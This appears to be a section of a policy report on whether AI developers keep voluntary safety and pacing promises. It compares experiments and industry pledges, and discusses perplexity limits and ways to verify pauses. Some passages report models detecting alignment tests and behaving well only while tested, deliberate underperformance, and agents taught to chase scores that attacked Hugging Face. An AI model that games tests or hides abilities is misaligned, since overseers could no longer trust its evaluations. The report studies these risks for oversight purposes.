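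The theory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) predicts that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about the tipping point is small and fails when it is large. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the cutoff is a range of about 16 chips. Within a range that narrow, each chip cuts the risk by at least six percentage points, which benefits the person who buys it enough to cover its €1 cost.

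AI developers are probably far on the wrong side of that line, because nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether current methods will ever produce one. The students at least knew the range and the odds. In related experiments, players cooperated even less when they did not know the odds.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports, however, that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. In the 2012 experiment, purely selfish players would have given nothing when the threshold was uncertain, but the most common contribution was ten chips, exactly the number that each player could buy cheaply. Many players stopped there rather than buy the more expensive chips. Similarly, developers in 2026 accepted delays of a few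 weeks but never gave way to a rival.

### Letting players grade each other's promises

Peer pressure might make up for weak incentives. The Paris climate agreement relies on it, since countries choose their own pledges and then review each other's progress. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this with 195 students, who played a similar game in 39 groups of five, always with an uncertain threshold. In some groups, players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

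Grading raised the groups' targets and pledges more clearly than their contributions. The best result came when players knew in advance that the others would grade their actions at the end. Contributions were 19% higher than without grading, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84% to 62%. With only ten groups in each of these two versions, this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.112). Experiments with other forms of pledge and review have given more encouraging results, so the details of the procedure may matter.

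Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. If companies behave similarly, a developer's refusal to promise predicts its behavior better than a promise does. Free riding in the first of two rounds also hurt groups. In the 11 most successful groups, almost nobody gave five chips or fewer in that round. The six worst groups averaged 1.7 such players each, and the other members responded by giving less in the second round.

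The players also graded themselves more leniently than others graded them. When the grading came at the end, they gave themselves an average of 2.4 and received 3.6 from the others, even though everyone had seen the same contributions. This is a small piece of evidence against letting a developer decide whether it has kept its own promise, although the players who graded themselves most leniently did not behave differently later in the game.

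### Contributions that bind only if enough others contribute

Conditional promises do better in the laboratory when the rules of the game carry them out automatically. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, tested a scheme in which each player picks a number, k, and offers to pay if at least k players contribute in total. This resembles an assurance contract, except that each player chooses their own threshold instead of accepting a common one.

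In the introduction's example, each of the five developers loses 10 by delaying and gains 4 from every developer that delays. A developer can safely name k = 3, because it comes out ahead if only three delay and loses nothing if fewer are willing. Reischmann and Oechssler call such an offer unexploitable.

Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if players make only unexploitable offers and keep switching to better ones, the process can settle only on efficient outcomes, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Subjects' choices fitted this prediction both when everyone knew that they all valued the public good equally and when valuations differed and were private. Contribution rates were also significantly higher than under ordinary voluntary giving.

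An outcome can be efficient even if some players don't take part. If three of the five developers delay and two race ahead, the two racers each gain 12, so neither would agree to change places with a developer that delayed. In an AI race, letting two developers race ahead might not be safe enough.

The experiment also does not test the hardest part of a real promise, which is keeping it. Once the conditions are met, the mechanism collects the contributions, so nobody can name k = 3 and then refuse to pay. The mechanism is also designed for repeated play, so people can learn which offers work. The results therefore support binding conditional agreements but provide little evidence about conditional statements that a board can later revise, such as the competitor appendix in Anthropic's policy.

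### Responsible Care: a promise without a target

Unlike students, companies have reputations, shareholders and years in which to act. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the program's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

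The codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. By the time of the first major study, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

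Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main statistical models they improved more slowly. Total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, which the industry could have presented as a success. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have changed non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to the non-members.

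The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. However, that method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study covers only toxic emissions, so it would not detect improvements in worker safety or emergency planning.

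King and Lenox contrast the programme with self-regulation in American nuclear power, which by one detailed account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Nuclear operators were fewer and competed less, and a government regulator was ready to punish those that fell short. The chemical industry eventually moved in that direction. According to a response to the findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a new management system had replaced the old codes and a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification.

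### The emergency braking pledge: a percentage and a deadline

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised that at least 95% of their light vehicles for the American market would have automatic emergency braking, which slows a car when the driver fails to react to an obstacle. The deadline was the production year ending in August 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) negotiated the pledge and published each company's progress.

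NHTSA reported that only four of the twenty automakers had made automatic emergency braking standard on more than half of their 2017 models. By 2020, ten had reached the 95% target, but five were still below half (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). All twenty had fulfilled the pledge by December 2023 (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

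The best evidence that the pledge had an effect comes from the automakers that acted late. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche equipped between 70% and 75% of their vehicles with autobrake in the second-to-last year and at least 96% in the last. Stellantis went from 43% in 2021 to over 95% a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). Gradual improvement alone can't easily explain a sudden jump just before a deadline, although falling costs or the timing of new models might account for some of it.

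The promise was also easy to keep. A system qualified if it cut a car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. In 2023, NHTSA proposed a legal standard requiring cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds of up to 50 mph. The carmakers reported their own figures and could stop once they had met the target.

The way the pledge counted vehicles also left gaps. Its last stage, due in 2025, included heavier vehicles of 8,500 to 10,000 pounds but applied the 95% threshold to a company's entire production. General Motors already met that threshold in 2023, although it fitted the brakes to just 6% of its heavier vehicles. It had kept the pledge as written, but most of its large pickups were sold without the brakes.

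IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on its finding that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes. This is good evidence that the brakes work but weaker evidence that the pledge made a difference, because IIHS did not compare the twenty companies with similar ones that had made no pledge. Many of these cars would probably have had the feature anyway, since buyers wanted it, it improved a car's safety rating and regulation was coming.

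### AI companies' promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do, but none promised to stop or slow down.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

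All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was especially low. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and the difference is whether Palantir scored zero or full marks. On either figure, at least ten companies scored zero.

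A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some high scores are also misleading. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically.

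The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues' automated searches covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies did not sign until July of that year, so a company could earn credit for something it had done before it promised. The researchers therefore recommend that companies report which actions they would not have taken without a commitment.

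### What the kept promises have in common

The braking pledge committed companies to an action that could be counted and set a deadline for it. Each company's score was published, and compliance cost little. Responsible Care had no common target or deadline. The experiments show that good drafting and regular progress reports are not enough to ensure that a promise is kept.

| Promise | Countable act and deadline | Could outsiders see who complied? | Did keeping it pay? | Result |
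|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, known threshold | Yes | Yes, exactly | Yes, if the others kept theirs | 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged |
| Chips, uncertain threshold | Yes | Yes, exactly | No, for the expensive chips | Most players gave less than they had pledged |
| Responsible Care | No | Partly, from emissions records | Unclear | Members improved no faster than others |
| Emergency braking | Yes | Yes, from company reports | Probably, given ratings and demand | All twenty met the main target |
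| White House, reporting capabilities | Countable but undated | Yes | Yes, as advertising | All 16 companies complied |
| White House, protecting weights | No | Mostly not | Unclear, as the benefits are hard to see | Little public evidence of compliance |

The students who did not know the threshold had pledged an exact number of chips, to be paid minutes later in front of everybody. Most of them still broke their pledges, because the expensive chips cost more than they returned. The 2016 experiment added a public grade, but contributions still fell short of pledges on average. Exact, public pledges make it easy to see when someone breaks a promise, but that alone may not give people enough reason to keep a promise that goes against their interests.

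They can still help when a promise is easy to keep and the main obstacle is delay or inattention, as it may have been for the slower carmakers. They also make it possible to identify who has failed to keep a promise. In the chemical industry, King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a separate law required facilities to publish their emissions.

This comparison rests on a few cases that were not chosen at random. The braking pledge had all four favourable features, so it can't show which mattered. The 2012 experiment is more informative on this point because its versions differed only in what players knew about the threshold or the loss.

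### Who chooses to promise

Firms tend to promise what they already mean to do, which makes promises look more effective than they are. Suppose 12 of 20 companies were going to fit a safety device anyway. If all 20 promise to fit it and do so, compliance is perfect, but the promise changed the behaviour of at most eight companies.

Something like this probably happened with both the braking pledge and the White House commitments. Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo had automatic emergency braking on at least 93% of their new vehicles by the 2018 production year, five years before the deadline, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the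 early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments.

Pledges can also attract firms with poor records. King and Lenox found that firms with higher emissions than others of their size and type were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. A company with a poor record has more to gain from looking like everyone else, especially if nobody checks. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often bears the costs when it fails to regulate itself, which gives a careless firm a reason to join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

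Signing a pledge therefore reveals little about how careful an AI developer is. We learn more from how it acts when keeping the promise puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic dropped its original pause commitment before it required a pause, so that promise was never tested this way.

### From students and carmakers to AI developers

The experiments are informative even though the players were students with a few euros at stake. The prediction that cooperation would collapse when the threshold was uncertain came from an analysis of incentives that does not depend on the size of the sums. AI developers face a similar conflict between what is best for each and what is best for all.

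Higher stakes could make companies either less or more cooperative than the students. The students gave more than selfish players would have, and a listed company with billions at risk may be less generous. But a chief executive who caused a catastrophe might die in it, while a student who caused one in the game lost about €15. Companies also deal with each other for years under their own names, while the players in the 2016 experiment knew one another only by a letter of the alphabet.

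In some ways, the laboratory experiments make pledges look more effective than they would be in practice. Players could see exactly what everyone else had contributed, but AI developers cannot see what their rivals are training. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that real climate pledges are harder to compare than those in their experiment, because countries express them in different terms. AI developers' pledges are also hard to compare, because the developers define dangerous capability levels differently.

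The most important difference is that no player in the threshold experiments had to give up a lead or stop so that a rival could finish first. Every player started with the same resources, and the games had no winner. An experiment on the stop-and-assist clause would need unequal players, a large prize for the winner and an ambiguous signal that the end was near.

The carmakers' case is even less like that situation. A company that fitted the brakes kept selling cars and could advertise the improvement, and it had seven years to comply. It also didn't need to trust its competitors, since its own cars became safer whatever they did.

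The braking pledge is a better precedent for the smaller measures that developers have adopted. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research can be measured, and it has been only a modest burden so far. If an outside body published how long each developer actually waited with each model, companies that lagged on this measure might catch up, as the carmakers did. This would be less likely to work once waiting two weeks meant losing the lead.

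## Writing a trigger that can be measured

Anthropic's 14-day wait is easy to measure, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a company is to AGI. A developer that promises to give way near AGI therefore has to choose a measurable proxy for it. The choice matters a great deal because, in late 2026, both the apparent leader and the apparent distance to AGI depended on the measure used.

### What a usable trigger needs

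A trigger needs a quantity, a threshold, a named measurer and a measurement date. A number alone is not enough. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents reported by The Information and cited in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Accountants can count profits, but profits depend on prices and customers as well as on what a system can do, so a dangerous system that its owner never sold would earn nothing.

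Someone other than the developer making the promise should do the measuring, since even students in an experiment graded themselves too generously. In a passage on recursive self-improvement, OpenAI wrote that governments should develop common ways to measure. Fixed test dates stop a developer from putting off an unwelcome result. They also limit how late the warning can be. With a test every six months, a rival could be almost six months past the threshold before anyone knew.

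Developers may try to manipulate the result in either direction, depending on the promise. If Alder has promised to give way to a rival that is ahead, Alder has a reason to exaggerate its model's abilities, and so does a rival that wants Alder out of the race. If all developers have agreed to stop at a certain level of capability, each has a reason to make its model look weaker than it is. Secret test questions are a fair defence against exaggeration, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks, but they do little against a developer that makes its model underperform on purpose.

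A rival's conduct can also trigger a release clause. The one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI change what it has promised everyone else if a competitor is careless.

### Three judgements in one clause

Whoever applies the stop-and-assist clause must judge how near a project is to AGI, whether it is ahead of OpenAI, and whether it is careful enough to deserve help. Forecasters can estimate how near AGI is and benchmarks can compare models, but assessing a project's safety requires auditors with inside access. OpenAI's example trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, addresses only how near the project is to AGI.

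Even that part is ambiguous in a close race. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and OpenAI and two rivals are equally likely to get there first. If "success" means being first, each has a chance of about 23%, so none of them meets the trigger and OpenAI owes no help. If it means building AGI at all within the two years, even in third place, each might have a 60% chance. All three would then meet the trigger, and OpenAI would owe help to both of its rivals.

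### Had a rival met OpenAI's trigger by late 2026?

In March 2026 one commentator argued that rivals had already met OpenAI's trigger. The commentator combined a public ranking of models, in which competitors did better than OpenAI, with Altman's statements about how soon AGI would arrive. It is fair to hold a company to its chief executive's forecasts, and if Altman believed his, he could hardly object to the two-year horizon.

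The argument has gaps. A ranking of released models leaves out whatever each company is holding back, and the order can change with the next launch. It also compares today's products rather than estimating who will build AGI. Altman's timelines concern the arrival of AGI, so they do not establish that any particular competitor has a better-than-even chance. A chief executive raising money also has reasons to sound optimistic. OpenAI has since used more cautious language about one of its dates. The Decoder quotes the company's belief that by March 2028 it may have "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" alongside its own researchers. That would be a large change but well short of AGI as OpenAI defines it.

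The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, is better evidence of who is ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 167, so on this measure Anthropic was behind OpenAI and the clause did not apply to Anthropic. OpenAI's lead may be short in time, because Epoch found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a one-point gap equals less than a month of progress.

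Ranking models by practical usefulness can give the opposite result. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model but found it worse than its predecessors for many purposes, and kept using mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One user's preference is weak evidence about a race to AGI, but OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so usefulness may be the better measure.

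Estimates of how near AGI is vary even more. METR measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. If a trigger required a model to handle a month's work, or about 160 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would meet it under only one of the three scoring rules. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

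Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these horizons overstate what AI can do in messy real work. Data from inside OpenAI showed that the length of research task its systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The evidence is also mixed on whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI saw no acceleration in one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on that kind of task, which may explain the difference.

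In 2026, forecasts of when AGI would arrive ranged from a few years away to about 2050. A forecaster whose median is 2050 would put the chance that anyone builds AGI by late 2028 far below one half, and the chance that a particular company does so even lower.

As of late 2026, probably no rival had met the trigger, mainly because OpenAI was not clearly behind anyone. But someone who expected AGI by 2028 and judged models by their usefulness could honestly conclude the opposite, and nothing in the Charter would prove them wrong.

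### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This might settle some of these arguments. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

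Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% to three correct tokens. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 0.80. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.2, the same as if the model had spread its probability equally over 2.2 tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI takes the measurement after pretraining, on a part of its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw large jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could set off a rapid series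 of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than the methods for monitoring models can improve.

He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay above each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. (Altman and Brockman later called perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ, as People Matters reports, and wanted the first threshold to prioritize monitoring.) The condition for stopping can be a number, but the condition for starting again is still vague. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, and somebody would have to decide when a successor was good enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

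It is also hard to predict how soon a given limit would be reached. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to a limit of 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

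The new rate may not last. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, so the steep line may show OpenAI catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Perplexity could still be useful as a limit under either explanation, but both are reasons not to predict a date from the graph.

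### What a perplexity limit would miss

The most serious problem is that a model can become much more capable while its perplexity stays the same. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so the measurement doesn't capture anything it adds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki, publishes Anthropic's loss curve and makes this point using data from both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the following figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

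| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also have similar perplexity.

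A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that flawed training environments can directly teach agents to chase scores, which is roughly how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) adds that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training. These AI researchers could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

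Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem, and people are already working on it. Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models compress a 1,000-byte file equally well, but one divides it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 and the other into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.96. The second model looks worse, although the total loss is 240 in both cases. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the difference, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. It could make this comparison because it had access to the data and uses the same tokens as OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build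 a shared test set for everyone else.

Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would close about 13% of the remaining gap, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half of it. Equal drops in score could therefore reflect very unequal gains in capability, and the largest gains might come near the floor.

A developer could also cheat to stay within the limit. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler changes are harder to judge, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training objective other than predicting the next one, because a company might have honest reasons for either. The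 auditor would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

Even if companies complied honestly, researchers could keep finding better training methods that the limit stopped them from using in a large run. A thief could take these unused methods, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods as well. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates, and they note that Pachocki doesn't name one.

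Their verdict seems right for a shared limit. Perplexity is at least better than computing power, the obvious alternative. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so a limit at that level would have missed them. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks taken after all training is finished and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Perplexity is much less useful for the stop-and-assist clause, because it could show which company has the best base model but not which one is close to AGI or careful.

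### Which developer is safer

Developers publish some evidence about safety in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's recent cards include an automated score for misaligned behaviour, which is 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, and 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. These scores allow a rough ranking of Anthropic's own models, but ranking Anthropic against OpenAI would require somebody to run the same test on both companies' models.

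The results of a shared test would still be open to doubt, because models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. In a November 2026 study, METR researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. A model that detects an alignment test can behave well until the test ends. More capable models are likely to be better at this, so the leading developer may look safer than it is. Under a clause like OpenAI's, that error would make a rival seem to deserve help when helping it was most dangerous.

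Incidents are harder to stage. Among those known from 2026, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face looks worse than anything Anthropic disclosed, but this comparison depends on what each company noticed and reported. A developer with poor monitoring may have a clean record because it missed incidents.

Outside assessments compare companies by the same criteria but mostly cover their policies. SaferAI's overall scores for Anthropic and OpenAI were one percentage point apart, which is too small a gap for any sensible trigger to depend on. Such assessments can show that a company falls short of a minimum standard, but they can seldom show which of two similar companies is safer. A trigger should therefore depend on whether the rival meets a fixed list of requirements. The Charter's term "safety-conscious" is closer to this kind of test than "safer" would have been, although OpenAI never wrote the list.

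### Pausing when anyone's model fails a test

A trigger can also be defined without a ranking. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research whenever a model fails. The developer of that model would notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after studying the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

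| Version | Why developers pause | Nearest thing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate pauses |
| Agreement | They have promised one another to pause under set conditions | OpenAI's proposal for common limits |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | Embedded evaluators, who work inside individual companies and cannot order a pause |
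| Law | The law requires them to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities | Amodei's request that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days |

Developers have adopted only parts of this scheme. They test their models and sometimes pause, but they don't coordinate their pauses. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, its rivals went on releasing models.

That missing step would also make developers more willing to report a failure. A company that pauses alone falls behind as soon as it admits its model is dangerous, but it loses much less by being honest if its rivals have to pause too. However, a company far behind could use a failed test to hold up the leaders, since it would have the least to lose from a general pause. Having an auditor repeat the test before notifying anyone would prevent most of this. Alaga and Schuett regarded antitrust law as a major obstacle.

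### A sample clause

Here is a stricter version of the trigger in the promise that the invented developer Alder made.

> On 1 March and 1 September each year, five assessors, appointed and paid by a public body, will examine Alder and every competitor that applies. Alder will end its frontier training within 30 days if at least four assessors find that one competitor meets three conditions. First, the competitor has at least an even chance of building, within 24 months, a system that does 60% of a secret sample of paid computer-based tasks as well as the median professional. Second, its best model, released or not, beat Alder's on the assessors' tests at this examination and the previous one. Third, it met every item on the assessors' published list of safety requirements, and the assessors found no serious incident in the past year that it had failed to report. If Alder withholds a model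 or a record, the assessors will treat Alder as behind. A competitor that withholds one cannot qualify.

Under these terms, Alder gains nothing by hiding a model, nor does a rival by refusing inspection. If two rivals qualify, Alder stops and does not have to choose between them.

The first condition is still a forecast. It could be wrong even if four experts agreed on it, and in 2026 it would have been hard to find four who did. The 60% figure is also arbitrary. A system that could automate AI research might fail a test based on the work of accountants and translators, yet become far more capable within months.

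The second condition protects Alder from ending its training over one lucky result, but it also delays the trigger. A competitor that overtook Alder in mid-March would not qualify until the following March, when half of the two years could have passed. Both companies will also train their models on tasks that resemble the tests. The assessors can replace the tests, but that makes scores harder to compare between examinations.

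Models that recognise tests weaken the third condition. The assessors would then have to rely more on how the company works than on how its model behaves in tests, even though a company with excellent procedures can have a badly aligned model.

If the line were written down, Alder would at least know when it must act, whereas players in the climate experiments had to guess where the threshold was. Nobody would know from the written line where the danger starts, though. The assessors might also not be independent, because a government that regards Alder as a national champion could appoint people who would never find a foreign competitor careful enough.

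## Checking that a developer has stopped

Suppose the assessors find that a competitor has met all three conditions, and Alder announces that it has ended its frontier training. Alder's rivals may be deciding whether to slow down too, so they need a way to confirm that the training has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can collapse if a firm can race in secret for long enough, so checks have to be quick as well as accurate.

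What an outsider has to establish depends on the promised act.

| Promised act | What an outsider has to establish | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| End large training runs | No such run is under way on any computers the developer owns or rents | Split the run into small jobs, or train in a partner's data centre |
| Stop equivalent work too | Staff and chips freed by the pause are not making models more capable in another way | Move the pretraining team to reinforcement learning |
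| Hold back a finished model | Nobody inside the company uses it, least of all to build its successor | Cancel the launch and carry on using the model |
| Assist a rival | The rival has received people, computing power or methods that it can use | Send outdated code and staff it can spare |

Assistance to the rival is the easiest of these to confirm, because the rival can report whether it arrived and was useful. It is probably hardest to confirm that the developer hasn't switched to equivalent work, because an outsider would need to know what staff worked on before the pause and judge whether their new projects serve the same purpose. A developer could keep a promise to stop pretraining and still use the same people and chips to develop more capable frontier models through reinforcement learning.

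### Logs, chips and electricity

The software that runs a data centre records which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. An auditor can use these logs to estimate the size of a training run. If training uses 40% of the speed of a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^21 operations in six weeks. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy about 69,000 such chips for six weeks, and an auditor with complete logs could hardly miss it.

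The logs may be incomplete, though, because a developer can leave out a cluster that it rents or that belongs to a subsidiary. It can also make one large run look like dozens of small ones by repeatedly saving the half-trained model, stopping the job and resuming it under another name. To catch this, the auditor has to trace which saved weights each job started from. A developer could also falsify the records, but the auditor can compare them with invoices from cloud providers or repeat a short stretch of training to see whether it produces the recorded result.

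In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed building part of this check into the chips. Their firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded run could have produced the snapshots. This might expose a run the developer had left out of its records. Inspectors would also have to track chip sales, because the scheme fails if a developer can collect enough unmonitored chips.

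*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The authors found that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. A developer that wanted to prove it had paused in 2026 would therefore have had to rely mainly on people and ordinary records. Security features that need new chips would also not cover older chips, which would have to be replaced first.

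Outsiders can learn some things about a data centre without the developer's help. Satellite images show its size and cooling equipment, and the electricity supplier knows how much power it draws. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 69,000 chips need about 100 megawatts. That is enough for outsiders to detect a large secret site. They would learn much less about a pause, because a developer that stops training will normally use the chips to serve customers, and the site would draw about as much power as before.

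### Employees who report a breach

Employees may know things that logs don't record, such as a verbal instruction to rename a project or the real purpose of an experiment. So many employees have signed the open letter on pacing that a company planning a large secret run could not count on all of them to stay silent. A small, loyal team might still keep a secret, particularly if they all own shares in the company.

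Employees also have to believe they can speak safely. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but worries that they will discourage others from talking to outsiders. Private interviews with evaluators would help, as long as managers cannot tell who said what.

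### METR's access at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can combine several of these methods, because they can read the records and ask staff to explain them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also could not catch a developer breaking a pause, because that happens months before outsiders have a new model to test.

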